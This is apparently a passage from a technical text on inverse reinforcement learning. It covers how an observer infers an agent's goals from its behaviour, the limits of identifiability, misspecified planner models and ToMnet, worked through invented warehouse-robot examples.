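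Suppose the observer uses what it has learnt to plan for the machine, but with a discount rate of 0.5 instead of 0.9. If fuel is a means, going by the pump is now worth 2.5 and going directly is worth 4. If fuel is an end, going by the pump is worth 7 − 2.5 = 4.5 and going directly is worth 2. The two reward functions fitted the old behaviour equally well, but they now give opposite best routes.

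A much smaller change can have the same effect. Applying a potential of −100 for the pump and 0 elsewhere to the first reward function gives a penalty of 90 for reaching the pump and a reward of 105 for driving on to the gate. At a discount rate of 0.90, the detour is still worth 4.5. At 0.89 it is worth only 3.45, less than the 4 for going directly, although the detour is still the better route under the original reward function.

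Changes in the dynamics (how actions lead to new states) cause similar errors through S′-redistribution. Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a slippery grid. An agent that tries to move right lands to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right, each with probability 1/3, and it slips the same way in the other directions. The following numbers are invented to fit their example.

| Where the agent lands | First reward function | Second reward function |
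|---|---|---|
| Directly right | 3 | −3 |
| Directly left | −3 | 3 |
| Diagonally to the right | 0 | 3 |
| Diagonally to the left | 0 | −3 |
| Directly up or down | 0 | 0 |

Trying to move right earns (3 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 1 on average under the first reward function and (−3 + 3 + 3) / 3 = 1 under the second. Under both, trying to move left earns −1 and trying to move up or down earns 0, so the agent tries to move right in either case. If the floor then dries and the agent always lands where it aims, the first reward function favours going right and the second favours going left, so an observer that had inferred the wrong one would send the agent the wrong way.

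Skalse and Abate prove that this danger exists for any change in the dynamics, and for any change in the discount rate as long as the agent's actions affect where it goes. However small the change, some reward functions that fit the old behaviour are as far apart under the new conditions as Skalse and Abate's distance measure allows.

These results describe the worst case. An observer could reasonably doubt that a machine has a penalty of 90 and a reward of 105 that almost cancel, or that it is rewarded for slipping sideways. But that doubt would come entirely from the observer's prior, because the observed behaviour gives no reason for it.

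### Agents that discount in other ways

So far, each step of delay has reduced the weight of a reward by the same factor (exponential discounting). Research on human behaviour suggests that people are closer to hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward t steps away has a weight of 1 / (1 + kt). *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) shows how hyperbolic discounting makes preferences change over time.

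In their example, the value of joining a gym is −1, of exercising −16, and of the benefits afterwards 30. With k = 1, the weights are 1, 1/2 and 1/3. Before joining, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so it is better than staying at home. After joining, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so going home is better.

The agent's behaviour depends on how it handles the conflict. A resolute agent sticks to its original plan, so it joins and exercises. A naive agent joins but then goes home. A sophisticated agent foresees that it wouldn't exercise, so it never joins.

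Skalse and Abate then ask what an observer could infer if all three agents made noisy choices, as in the Boltzmann-rational model. For naive and sophisticated agents, the remaining ambiguity is a modified form of potential shaping. For all three agents, the observer can't in general infer which policy would be best under a different way of discounting.

An invented variation on the gym example shows why. Suppose joining *earns* 14, exercising costs 46, going home after joining costs 30, and the benefits are still worth 30. A naive agent values joining at 14 − 23 + 10 = 1, as before. Once it has joined, exercising is worth −31 and going home is worth −30, so it still prefers going home by 1. The observer would see the same behaviour under both reward functions.

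However, an adviser that discounts exponentially at 0.9 would give opposite advice under the two reward functions. Under the original, joining and exercising is worth −1 − 14.4 + 24.3 = 8.9, so the adviser would recommend it. Under the new one, it is worth 14 − 41.4 + 24.3 = −3.1, so the adviser would recommend staying at home. This is a problem for a system meant to learn people's long-term interests from their short-sighted choices. Skalse and Abate's results cover tasks that always end within a fixed number of steps. In nearly all such tasks, the problem arises whenever the two ways of discounting give the next step a different weight relative to the present one.

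### Watching in more than one environment

When the remaining candidate goals predict the same behaviour in one environment, the observer can look for another environment where their predictions differ. Amin and Singh give the example of an agent that always takes the shortest path through a maze to a square x and stays there. It may value only x, or it may also value a square y on the way. The observer can find out by moving the walls. If the agent goes to y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11, it values y, and the observer also learns something about how much.

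They prove that an experimenter with complete control over the dynamics can identify the reward of every state to any desired accuracy, up to the choice of units, in two stages:

1. Pair up the states, and in each pair let the agent choose which of the two to stay in. Discard the losers and repeat until one state is left, which is the best. Find the worst state in the same way.
2. For every other state, let the agent choose between staying there and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. Adjust α until the agent is indifferent. If the worst state is worth 0 and the best is worth 1, this state is worth 1 − α.

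An agent that is indifferent at α = 0.3, for example, values the state at 0.7. One experiment can test all the states at once. Each round halves the uncertainty about α, so seven rounds bring the error below 0.01.

Few observers have that much control. Amin and Singh therefore also tested an experimenter that could only put up walls in a maze of 100 squares. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1, and the rest were worth nothing. After each observation, the algorithm looked for the maze guaranteed to rule out the most reward functions. After 25 mazes, the largest error for any square averaged 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that picked mazes at random. With only one maze, the best result was an error above 5. In all of these tests, the agent behaved optimally and the experimenter saw its whole policy in each maze.

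Cao and colleagues prove that, for maximum-entropy agents, two environments can be enough to recover the reward function up to a constant if their dynamics differ sufficiently or the agent discounts differently in each. An observer can rarely change how another agent discounts, but a risk of cancellation that the agent knows about has the same effect. In the yard, a 4 in 9 chance of cancellation after each step would reduce the machine's discount rate from 0.9 to 0.5. With β = 1, the machine would then stop at the pump 18 per cent of the time if fuel was a means and 92 per cent if it was an end.

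An observer can also watch several agents instead of moving one between environments. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) considers agents that have the same reward function but act in different environments. A warehouse robot could use this approach with a fleet of identical machines at different sites.

Observing behaviour in two environments can still leave several candidate reward functions. According to *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022), this happens when shaping the reward function with one set of potentials in the first environment and another set in the second produces the same new reward function. For example, adding 3 to the reward for both of the machine's options in the yard changes none of its choices at any discount rate, because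 it starts there and never returns.

The guarantees also require limits on what the reward can depend on. Amin and Singh allow it to depend only on the state, and Cao and colleagues only on the state and the action. If it can also depend on the next state, potential shaping preserves the optimal policies under all dynamics, so rearranging the walls can't remove this ambiguity while the discount rate stays the same.

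### Choosing the next test

When tests are expensive, the observer should choose the one that it expects to reduce its uncertainty most. A standard measure of uncertainty is entropy:

H = −Σ Pr(g) · log₂ Pr(g), where the sum runs over the candidate goals

The entropy of the observer's probabilities over the agent's possible goals is 0 when the observer is certain and rises as the probabilities become more even. The expected information gain of a test is the current entropy minus the average entropy after the test, with each possible result weighted by its probability.

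In an invented example, the machine in the yard keeps driving to the pump. The observer considers three goals: making a delivery, for which it needs fuel (probability 0.50), having a full tank for its own sake (0.25), and parking in the shade beside the pump (0.25). The entropy is 1.5 bits. The observer can do one of two things and then watch whether the machine still goes to the pump:

- **Fill the tank in the yard.** Only a machine that wants the shade still has a reason to go.
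- **Cancel the delivery.** Only a machine that wants to make the delivery no longer has a reason to go.

Assume that the machine goes with probability 0.9 if it has a reason to and 0.1 if it doesn't. Bayes' rule then gives these results:

| Test and result | Probability of result | Delivery | Full tank | Shade | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank filled, machine goes | 0.30 | 17% | 8% | 75% | 1.04 |
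| Tank filled, machine stays away | 0.70 | 64% | 32% | 4% | 1.11 |
| Delivery cancelled, machine goes | 0.50 | 10% | 45% | 45% | 1.37 |
| Delivery cancelled, machine stays away | 0.50 | 90% | 5% | 5% | 0.57 |

Filling the tank leaves an average entropy of 0.30 × 1.04 + 0.70 × 1.11 = 1.09 bits, a gain of 0.41. Cancelling the delivery leaves 0.97 bits, a gain of 0.53, so the observer should try that first. Watching another ordinary trip to the pump would provide no information, because the trip is equally likely under all three goals.

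The best second test depends on the first result. If the machine still goes to the pump after the delivery is cancelled, filling its tank would gain another 0.53 bits, while repeating the cancellation would gain only 0.21. If it stays away, repeating the cancellation is the better choice because it would gain 0.21 bits, compared with 0.12 for filling the tank.

A test that gives more information overall may give less about the question the observer has to answer. Suppose the observer only has to decide whether to bring the machine fuel, which would help unless the machine wants the shade. For that decision, filling the tank gives 0.41 bits of information and cancelling the delivery gives only 0.17. The observer should therefore calculate how much each test would tell it about the decision, and weigh that against the harm the test might cause, since cancelling a real delivery could do more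 damage than misjudging the machine.

### Means and ends

Cutting the mouse's position off from the cheese showed that the position was only a means. The same test works for fuel. Suppose someone closes the road from the pump to the gate and the machine knows this. If fuel is only a means, reaching the pump is now worth nothing, and the machine should drive straight to the gate for a reward of 4. If it values reaching the pump at 7 and the direct route at 2, it should still go to the pump.

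This test assumes that waiting at the pump has no reward or penalty of its own. Potential shaping adds 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 for every step the machine waits there. Over an endless wait, these penalties reduce the value of going to the pump from 7 to −2, so the machine would drive straight to the gate under this reward function too.

It is doubtful that a machine like that really wants fuel as an end. In every possible yard, its optimal choices would match those of a machine that has the same discount rate and wants fuel as a means. One could reasonably say that the two machines have the same goal in different notation. The test still separates the two simpler hypotheses, which are the ones an observer would normally have in mind.

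A harder problem is that fuel has many uses. A machine that still fills up after its delivery is cancelled may be preparing for tomorrow's errand, or for one the observer has never heard of. The observer can learn more from how much it takes. If every errand on the site needs 40 litres or less, a machine that wants fuel only for those errands has little reason to collect 200, except as a reserve for delays. If it keeps collecting, it may want fuel for its own sake, or the observer's list of errands may be incomplete.

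An agent can also value fuel in both ways, like the agent in the maze that values y as well as x. To find out how much the agent values the fuel itself, the observer can offer fuel that the agent can't use for anything else, then gradually lengthen the road to the pump until the agent stops making the trip.

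## Choosing a model of how the other agent decides

The tests in the yard relied on the observer knowing the machine's planner. When the machine kept driving to the pump, the observer assumed that the machine tends to choose what it values more. Without that assumption, the same behaviour can point to the opposite goal.

In the corridor with point A to the machine's right and point B equally far to its left, one step to the right made A 88 per cent likely with β = 1. Now suppose that β = −1, so that the machine is more likely to take the worse action. If its goal is A, stepping right still costs 3 in total and stepping left 5, so the probability of stepping right is

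e³ / (e³ + e⁵) = 0.12

If its goal is B, on the left, the probability of a step to the right is 0.88. The same step now makes B 88 per cent likely to be the goal, and a second makes it 98 per cent likely.

An observer that considers both values of β equally likely learns from these steps only that the machine either wants A and chooses well or wants B and chooses badly, so the probabilities of A and B stay at 50 per cent each. If the machine reaches A and waits there for a turn, the probability of A rises to 76 per cent, because a machine that wanted B and chose badly would probably have kept moving away from B.

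But waiting at A doesn't rule out every strange planner. Suppose the machine's reward function gives A the lowest reward, and its planner minimises total reward. That machine would also drive to A and stay there.

### Any goal fits any behaviour under some planner

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider an observer that knows the agent's policy π, which is what the agent will do in every situation. The observer wants to split π into a planner p and a reward function R, and can accept any pair that satisfies p(R) = π. They show (Theorem 1) that for every policy and every reward function, there is a planner that turns that reward function into that policy.

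The one-line proof is to choose a planner that returns the policy π whatever reward function it receives. A machine that always drives to the dock could therefore have the goal of reaching the loading bay, if its planner sends it to the dock whatever its goal is.

Watching the machine in more environments can't resolve the ambiguity, because the policy already covers all of them. This ambiguity is also more serious than the ambiguity from potential shaping, which leaves the best action the same, because the remaining reward functions can differ in every way, including which action is best.

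An observer that wants to help also has no policy that is safe under every possible reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a 2017 result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which implies that for any policy the helper follows, some reward function makes its loss at least half of the worst possible loss. If the worst possible loss is 10 points, every policy risks losing at least 5.

### Simple explanations that are wrong

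A planner that ignores its goal seems contrived, and the natural reply is to prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann test this reply using Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs an object. They describe three pairs that fit any policy and are nearly as simple as any pair could be, and they call these pairs degenerate:

- **(p_π, 0):** The planner p_π returns π for every reward function, so it also returns π when the reward is zero everywhere.
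- **(p_g, R_π):** The greedy planner p_g takes the action with the highest immediate reward. R_π gives 1 for the action that π would take and 0 for every other action, so the greedy planner always picks π's action.
- **(−p_g, −R_π):** The planner −p_g takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, so −p_g(−R_π) = p_g(R_π) = π.

This completes the proof of their Lemma 6, that all three pairs are compatible with π. If, for example, a carrier takes parcels to the loading bay and sometimes chooses a poor route, the three pairs imply very different ways to help it.

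| Pair | What the carrier wants | What a helper would do |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary goal and an imperfect planner | To deliver its parcels | Show it a better route |
| (p_π, 0) | Nothing | Nothing, since no outcome is better than another |
| (p_g, R_π) | To do exactly what it does, poor routes included | Leave it alone |
| (−p_g, −R_π) | To do anything other than what it does | Stop each action it is about to take |

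The zero-reward pair is really a device description of the carrier, with an empty goal attached.

To see why the degenerate pairs are simple, start with any compatible pair (p, R). Applying p to R gives the policy, so a program for the pair needs only a short addition to become a program for π. Turning π into a degenerate pair takes another short addition, such as "return π whatever the input". If c is the length of the additions in bits, then

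K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(simplest compatible pair) + c

Suppose the simplest pair takes 800 bits and c is 20, so each degenerate pair takes at most 820 bits. If the pair people would consider correct takes 1,000 bits, a prior that halves the probability for every extra bit makes each degenerate pair at least 2^180 times as probable as that one.

Simplicity also fails to separate a goal from its opposite. If (p, R) fits the policy, so does (−p, −R), because the two minus signs cancel. If the minus signs add three bits to the description, the reversed pair starts with an eighth of the original's probability. More observations never change this ratio, because both pairs predict the same behaviour. In a programming language where minimising is the more basic operation, the reversed pair might be shorter.

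### What Armstrong and Mindermann prove

Theorem 1 and Lemma 6 need no assumption about simplicity. The results about complexity hold if the programming language can express the necessary operations in at most c bits. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that c is small in any reasonable language, since finding the action with the highest reward takes only a short loop, but there is no accepted definition of a reasonable language. Someone could design a language that describes the correct pair with the single symbol 0 and gives every other pair an extremely long description, and a preference for simplicity would then select the correct pair. Switching between two given languages changes the length of any description by at most a fixed amount, but the designer can make that amount as large as they like.

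They conjecture, but don't prove, that the pair people would endorse is much more complex than the degenerate ones, and they support this with qualitative arguments about humans. People's biases are full of detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, with a larger effect for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what is rational also differ between cultures and individuals, and one person may change their mind after hearing an argument. A pair that captures such judgements has to contain information that the policy doesn't.

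The conjecture is less convincing for a warehouse machine. If an engineer wrote a short route-finder and gave it a destination, that pair might be the simplest. The degenerate pairs would still be within c bits of it, but a difference of 20 bits would make the engineer's pair about a million times more probable under the prior. Simplicity could then help the observer reject the degenerate pairs, as long as the observer had chosen a language in which route-finders are easy to describe. It would help much less in rejecting the reversed pair, which might be only a few bits longer than the engineer's.

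Taking running time into account doesn't remove the problem. The planner p_π doesn't need to evaluate a reward function, so it runs about as fast as the policy itself.

### Adding known biases to the model

One way to avoid the degenerate pairs is to consider only planners with known human biases. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting. Its simulated agents walk through a small grid to find somewhere to eat. Each restaurant provides one reward on arrival and another a step later, so a nearby doughnut can tempt an agent that would rather have eaten at the vegetarian cafe.

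A naive agent sets out for the cafe by the shortest path, which takes it past a doughnut shop, and gives in to the temptation to stop there. A sophisticated agent expects to give in, so it takes a longer route that avoids the shop. The observer jointly infers the agent's preferences, beliefs, discount strength, noise and type (naive or sophisticated).

In one test, the agent chose doughnuts twice and the cafe once, reaching the cafe by the long route. An observer whose model included hyperbolic discounting gave a 59 per cent probability that the agent preferred the cafe. An observer without it inferred a preference for doughnuts and had to treat the cafe trip as noise. When 50 people saw the same three trips, 54 per cent thought the agent preferred the cafe. The margin of error was 7 points, so this is weak evidence that most people would make that inference.

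Modelling a bias helps only if the observed agent has it. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline despite working through the night. An observer that explains everything by hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing at night, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

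### Learning the planner from data

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner instead of choosing it from a list. They used a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. Adjusting the network's weights changes the planner, while adjusting the reward function with the weights fixed changes the inferred rewards.

An observer can't determine both how an agent plans and what rewards it seeks from the agent's behaviour alone. "On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference" (Shah et al., 2019) therefore assumes that an agent plans in the same way in similar tasks, and adds one of two further assumptions. The first is that the observer knows the rewards in some of the tasks and can learn the agent's planner from those. The second is that the agent is close to optimal, so the observer first trains a neural network to plan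 optimally, then adjusts this model of the planner and the estimated rewards together to fit the agent's behaviour.

Shah and colleagues tested both versions on 12 simulated agents in 14-by-14 grids. Some were short-sighted, some discounted hyperbolically, some misjudged the risk of slipping, and half also made random mistakes. To score an inferred reward function, they planned optimally for it and measured what fraction of the highest possible true reward the plan earned.

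| How the observer got its planner | Average share of the possible reward |
|---|---|
| Trained it to imitate an optimal agent | 67.0% |
| Trained it to imitate a Boltzmann-rational agent | 79.7% |
| Learnt it from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Started from optimal planning, then adjusted it with the rewards | 86.4% |
| Learnt it with the rewards from scratch | 2.6% |

The planner learnt from scratch was nearly useless for finding rewards but the best at predicting what agents would do. In new grids with the same rewards and different walls, it predicted 72 per cent of an optimal agent's actions, compared with 64 per cent for the version that started from optimal planning. This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, under which a planner and a reward function can together fit behaviour well even if the reward function is wrong.

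Learning the planner also has the drawback that a network plans less accurately than an exact algorithm. When the agent was optimal, an exact planner recovered 98 per cent of the possible reward, about ten percentage points more than the network that started from optimal planning. But the exact planner recovered only 9 per cent when an otherwise optimal agent made random mistakes.

A warehouse robot could use the method based on known rewards if it had work orders for some of the machine's trips. It would learn from those trips how the machine plans, then use that to infer the machine's goals on trips without work orders. The method would fail if the machine planned differently on the trips without work orders.

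### Reading the program as well as the behaviour

Theorem 1 is about behaviour, but an observer may also be able to look inside the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker game in which Alice calls with a full house. Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently.

She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and judge from his confidence that he will win. In this hand the two goals are exact opposites, and both lead her to call.

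Examining her decision procedure could settle the question. In one version, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. In the other, she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. This works only if the observer can tell which part of the procedure represents her chance of winning. The observer can't rely on labels for this, because a program's labels may be wrong and a brain has none.

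*Anthropomorphisation vs value learning* reports the stronger claim that even an agent's full algorithm doesn't determine its goal or its rationality. An observer can describe a poker algorithm that calls when its cards are good as seeking money, or as wanting to avoid money but reversing every decision. Knowing the algorithm may rule out some accounts of how the agent decides, but the observer still has to choose among the remaining interpretations.

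### The assumption behind simulation

All of these methods depend on assumptions that the observer didn't learn from the agent's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. They concern which reward functions are likely and what counts as approximately rational behaviour. Examples include starting from optimal planning and requiring β to be positive.

An observer that simulates others makes a particularly strong normative assumption. When it uses its own policy to explain a machine's movements, it assigns a probability of 1 to its own planner and 0 to every other planner. This avoids the problem in Theorem 1, because the observer can accept only reward functions from which its own planner would produce the observed behaviour.

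But nothing the machine did justified that choice. The small-wheeled observer on the ramp had an explanation that covered the whole trip but was wrong. Even correct predictions of every movement wouldn't have shown that the two planners were the same.

In *Humans interpreting humans*, Armstrong argues that people do this to one another. If someone turns red, shouts at you and punches you, you conclude that they are angry without scanning their brain. Nearly everyone would agree, usually including the person who hit you. Armstrong's explanation is that humans all have much the same mental machinery for judging themselves and use it to judge others too, so other people's judgements of a person tend to agree with that person's own.

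He makes this an explicit assumption: one human's model of another's preferences and rationality is informative about the real ones. He adds that researchers often make it unknowingly when they choose scenarios and adjust a formal model until its agent looks human.

Agreement alone doesn't show that the shared judgements are right, since people whose minds work the same way would also make the same errors. Evans and colleagues' test has this limitation because it compared their model with human judges, and they name finding other standards as a priority. Still, it is hard to see how an answer about what a person wants could be correct if that person and everyone who knew them rejected it.

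For the warehouse machine, the argument from shared machinery works only if the two robots have planners from the same source. A weaker assumption is that somebody built the machine to do a job and that it does the job better than chance. This assumption excludes the reversed planner, and it is supported by the fact that manufacturers test their machines and don't sell ones that reliably do the opposite of their job. But that evidence depends on knowing what the manufacturers want, which the observer has to infer from their behaviour or from what they say, so at some point it has to assume that somebody is roughly rational.

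Learning about goals from labelled examples, as in the "flooping" argument, also relies on normative assumptions. The people who write the labels make these assumptions, and the observer adopts them.

### When the model is slightly wrong

Even a sensible model of how people's preferences lead to their behaviour will always get some details wrong. Skalse and Abate (2023) point out in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a complete model would answer many of the main questions of psychology and artificial intelligence, and they work out which errors are harmless.

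An observer that assumes Boltzmann-rational choice ranks all policies correctly as long as its only error is in the constant β, which must be positive. If the machine's β is 2 and the observer thinks it is 1, the observer infers rewards twice as large as the true ones, but doubling the rewards doesn't change the ranking of the policies.

The guarantee holds only if the observer can rescale the whole reward function. Suppose instead that it fixes the penalty for each step at 1 and infers only the penalty for a puddle. The dry route takes five steps, and the wet route takes three steps plus a true puddle penalty of 4, so the dry route is better by 2. With the wrong β, the observer infers a difference of 4 and so a puddle penalty of 6. If roadworks lengthen the dry route to eight steps, the observer will still recommend it, because it calculates a total penalty of 9 for the wet route. The true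 total for the wet route is 7, so the machine would do better to go through the puddle.

Skalse and Abate prove that no other kind of error is sure to preserve the full ranking. In many more cases, a weaker guarantee holds, and the observer still learns which policies are optimal. This requires only that the agent takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. An observer that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour has no such guarantee under any error.

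If the discount rate or the model of where actions lead is wrong, even the weaker guarantee fails for nearly any behavioural model. This result uses a strict standard, under which the inferred reward function must have *exactly* the right optimal policies. Skalse and Abate expect a nearly correct discount rate to give nearly correct policies, but they leave that case to later work.

### A hyperbolic discounter read as an exponential one

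Skalse and Abate's gym example shows how a wrong model of discounting can mislead an observer. The naive agent initially values joining and exercising 1 unit more than staying at home, but once it has joined, it values going home 1 unit more than exercising. If it chooses Boltzmann-rationally with β = 1, it joins 73 per cent of the time, and after joining it goes home 73 per cent of the time.

Now suppose the observer knows β but assumes that the agent discounts exponentially at 0.9 and that going home is worth 0 at either point. Because the agent usually goes home after joining, the observer infers that exercising and its benefits are together worth −1. An agent with consistent preferences would foresee this before joining, so the observer can explain why the agent joins only by giving joining itself a reward of 1, when the true reward is −1.

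The table compares the true and inferred values of the agent's three plans, all with a discount rate of 0.9.

| Plan | True value | Inferred value |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |
| Join, then go home | −1 | 1 |
| Join and exercise | 8.9 | 0.1 |

The observer would sign the agent up and send it home, which is the worst of the three plans. More data would only make the observer more confident in the reward function it inferred, because that function reproduces the agent's choices exactly. With the correct model of discounting, the observer would still face the ambiguity described earlier, but its candidates would include the true reward function.

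### How much small errors matter in practice

The gym agent's planner differs a lot from the one the observer assumed. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask what happens when the difference is small. They measure the difference by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become less alike.

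Hong and colleagues first show that when actions are continuous, as in steering, there is always a possible true policy that is very close to the assumed one but leads the observer to infer a badly wrong reward function. Their proof constructs this policy by changing the probabilities of exactly the actions the observer happened to see. They think real agents are unlikely to differ from a model in such a contrived way.

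Their second result excludes such cases by assuming that the logarithm of each action's probability is a sufficiently curved, single-peaked function of the reward parameters. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate makes someone prefer it to vanilla, raising it further must not make them go back to vanilla. The expected squared error in the inferred parameters is then at most

(2 / c) · D, averaged over the states that the agent visits

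where c measures the curvature. Suppose that c is 1, and that the observer expects a machine to turn right 88 per cent of the time when the true figure is 80. D is then 0.026, and the squared error is at most 0.052 on average. If the true figure is 84 per cent, the bound falls to 0.014. Halving the gap between model and machine therefore cuts the bound on the squared error to about a quarter.

In simulations and in a computer game that people played, Hong and colleagues also found that small errors in the model didn't cause large errors in the inferred rewards. But the bound assumes that the data would be enough to identify the right reward function if the model were correct, and it limits only the error in the reward parameters. A small error in those parameters can still lead to a much worse policy in a new environment.

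Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured the effect of larger errors by simulating agents with biases such as short-sightedness, optimism and an illusion of control. An observer that treated these agents as Boltzmann-rational often did worse than one that ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. The ramp example shows how this can happen, since watching the machine only made the observer confident of the wrong destination.

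Approximate models did much better. In many cases it was enough to assume the right type of bias, even at the wrong strength. Observers that mistook one form of short-sightedness for another also did better than those that assumed Boltzmann-rational choice.

Chan and colleagues also found that a bias can make an agent *easier* to read if the observer models it correctly. In a driving simulation, a car had to merge into traffic, and its driver had one of four possible reward functions. A driver that planned seven steps ahead behaved in much the same way under all four, so the observer learnt almost nothing. A driver that planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if it cared a lot about speed, and otherwise merged normally. Its behaviour gave the observer about one bit of information, equivalent to narrowing four equally likely possibilities to two. The experimenters knew the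 simulated agents' biases exactly, whereas an observer of real people would have to discover the biases first.

### Signs that the planner is wrong

An observer can discover that a planner is wrong only when the planner predicts something that doesn't happen. The degenerate pairs never make a wrong prediction, so the observer can exclude them only by making an assumption. The data do contain evidence of more ordinary errors.

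One such trace is an inferred goal that changes with the task. In an invented example, a machine chooses between a slow charger and a fast one, with a penalty of 1 for each metre it travels. When the slow charger is 2 metres away and the fast one 4, it picks the fast one nine times in ten. When the slow charger is 4 metres away and the fast one 6, it picks the slow one nine times in ten. The fast charger is 2 metres further away than the slow one in both cases, so a Boltzmann-rational machine with one reward function should pick it equally often in both. With β = 1, the observer infers that the fast charger is worth 4.2 more than the slow one in the first case and 0.2 less in the second.

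A machine that can plan only 5 metres ahead would behave like this even if its goal stayed the same, because it doesn't take the fast charger into account in the second case. The observer can test this explanation by putting the chargers 1 and 3 metres away, where a short-sighted machine should choose the fast one again. The comparison assumes the machine plans the same way each time. Shah and colleagues warn that people may not, because they use different rules of thumb for different kinds of task.

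Another trace is a run of "mistakes" in one direction. If missing a doorway to the left is as bad for a machine as missing it to the right, both are equally likely under the Boltzmann-rational model, and the probability that ten misses would all be on the same side is 1 in 512. The machine may have a worn wheel, or it may want something on that side that isn't on the observer's list. The observer can test this by watching it approach the doorway from the opposite direction. If it had been missing to its left, a worn wheel would still pull it to its left, but a machine attracted to something in the building would now miss to its right.

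Mistakes that become rarer over time suggest that the agent is still learning. An observer that assumes a fixed planner would treat its early errors as evidence about its goal. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study two kinds of learner. The first kind's average loss, compared with the best fixed policy, shrinks to zero. The second kind gradually becomes Boltzmann-rational. For each kind, they prove guarantees for some inference methods or prove that such guarantees are impossible. A warehouse robot observing a learner of the second kind should give more weight to the machine's recent trips than to its first ones, because the Boltzmann-rational model describes the recent trips better.

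## Learning to infer goals from many agents or from text

An observer with records of many agents can learn from them how goals and behaviour usually go together, and use that as its behavioural model for a new agent instead of its own planner or one that an engineer has written. Shah and colleagues' network learnt how an agent plans from that agent's own behaviour, whereas an observer that learns from a whole population starts with some information about an agent it has never seen.

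### Machine Theory of Mind

Psychologists call the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others "theory of mind". Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, trained a neural network called ToMnet to model simulated agents in this way. During training, ToMnet meets one agent after another. It receives records of some of the agent's past episodes and has to predict what the agent will do in the current one. It has three parts:

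- **The character network** turns each past episode into a list of numbers and adds the lists together: e_char = Σ f(past episode).
- **The mental-state network** summarises the current episode: e_mental = g(current episode so far, e_char).
- **The prediction network** combines both lists with the present state. It outputs a probability for each next action, and predicts which object the agent will take and where it will spend its time.

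The network's weights are the same for every agent, so they work like a prior about agents in general. The list e_char works like a posterior about one particular agent.

In the simplest test, the agents had no goals. Each picked one of five moves (up, down, left, right or stay) with its own fixed probabilities. If such an agent has made the same move on all k occasions, the exact probability that it will make that move again is

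(α + k) / (5α + k)

where α is small in a population of agents with strong habits and large in a population of erratic ones. The table applies this formula to two of the populations that Rabinowitz and colleagues used, and to an equal mixture of them.

| Population | Same move again, after one | Same move again, after five |
|---|---|---|
| Strong habits (α = 0.01) | 96% | 99% |
| Erratic (α = 3) | 25% | 40% |
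| Equal mixture | 61% | 99% |

ToMnet learnt to approximate the exact answer for whichever population it had trained on, and after training on a mixture, its predictions allowed for both kinds of agent. It did worse on populations it hadn't trained on. For example, an observer trained only on agents with strong habits will see an erratic agent go up once and give a 96 per cent probability that it will go up again, when the correct probability is 25 per cent.

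The next agents planned the best route to one of four objects in a small maze. After watching a single earlier trip, ToMnet could predict which object an agent would go for in a new maze. In one version, a fifth of the agents were penalised so heavily for moving that they generally took the closest object. ToMnet learnt to predict that an agent would seek out the same object again if it had made a long trip to reach it, but would take a nearby object if it had taken the closest one before.

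ToMnet only has to predict behaviour, so it doesn't have to split a policy into a planner and a reward function. This makes it flexible, but it also means good predictions don't show that it has identified a goal. In the maze task, an agent's favourite object was easy to read from e_char when e_char contained only two numbers. A harder task needed more numbers, and Rabinowitz and colleagues couldn't interpret these until they penalised the network for storing more information than it needed.

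The agents in the harder task were themselves neural networks. Some couldn't see the maze, some could see part of it but had no memory, and some had both partial sight and memory. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained ToMnet on 120 of these agents and tested it on another 120. The test agents came from new training runs, but they belonged to the same three types and preferred the same four objects. The results therefore show that ToMnet can model new individuals of a familiar type, but this test didn't examine whether it could model a new type of agent.

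ToMnet also learnt to predict actions based on false beliefs. In some episodes, the objects swapped places while an agent was on its way to something else. When the swap happened out of the agent's sight, ToMnet predicted that the agent would go back to where its favourite object had been, even though ToMnet's input showed the object's new position. It did this even when its training episodes contained no swaps. But it didn't sharply distinguish between what an agent could and couldn't see, and it overestimated how much distant swaps would affect behaviour.

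ToMnet could learn to output an agent's beliefs directly only from training data in which the agents reported those beliefs. Rabinowitz and colleagues doubt that this approach would scale, because such reports are rare in the real world. They also gave ToMnet a full view of the maze and didn't test it inside an agent that had to make its own decisions. *ToMCAT* (2025) moved toward such a test by using the same three-part design to model teammates.

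### Separating what an agent wants from what it believes

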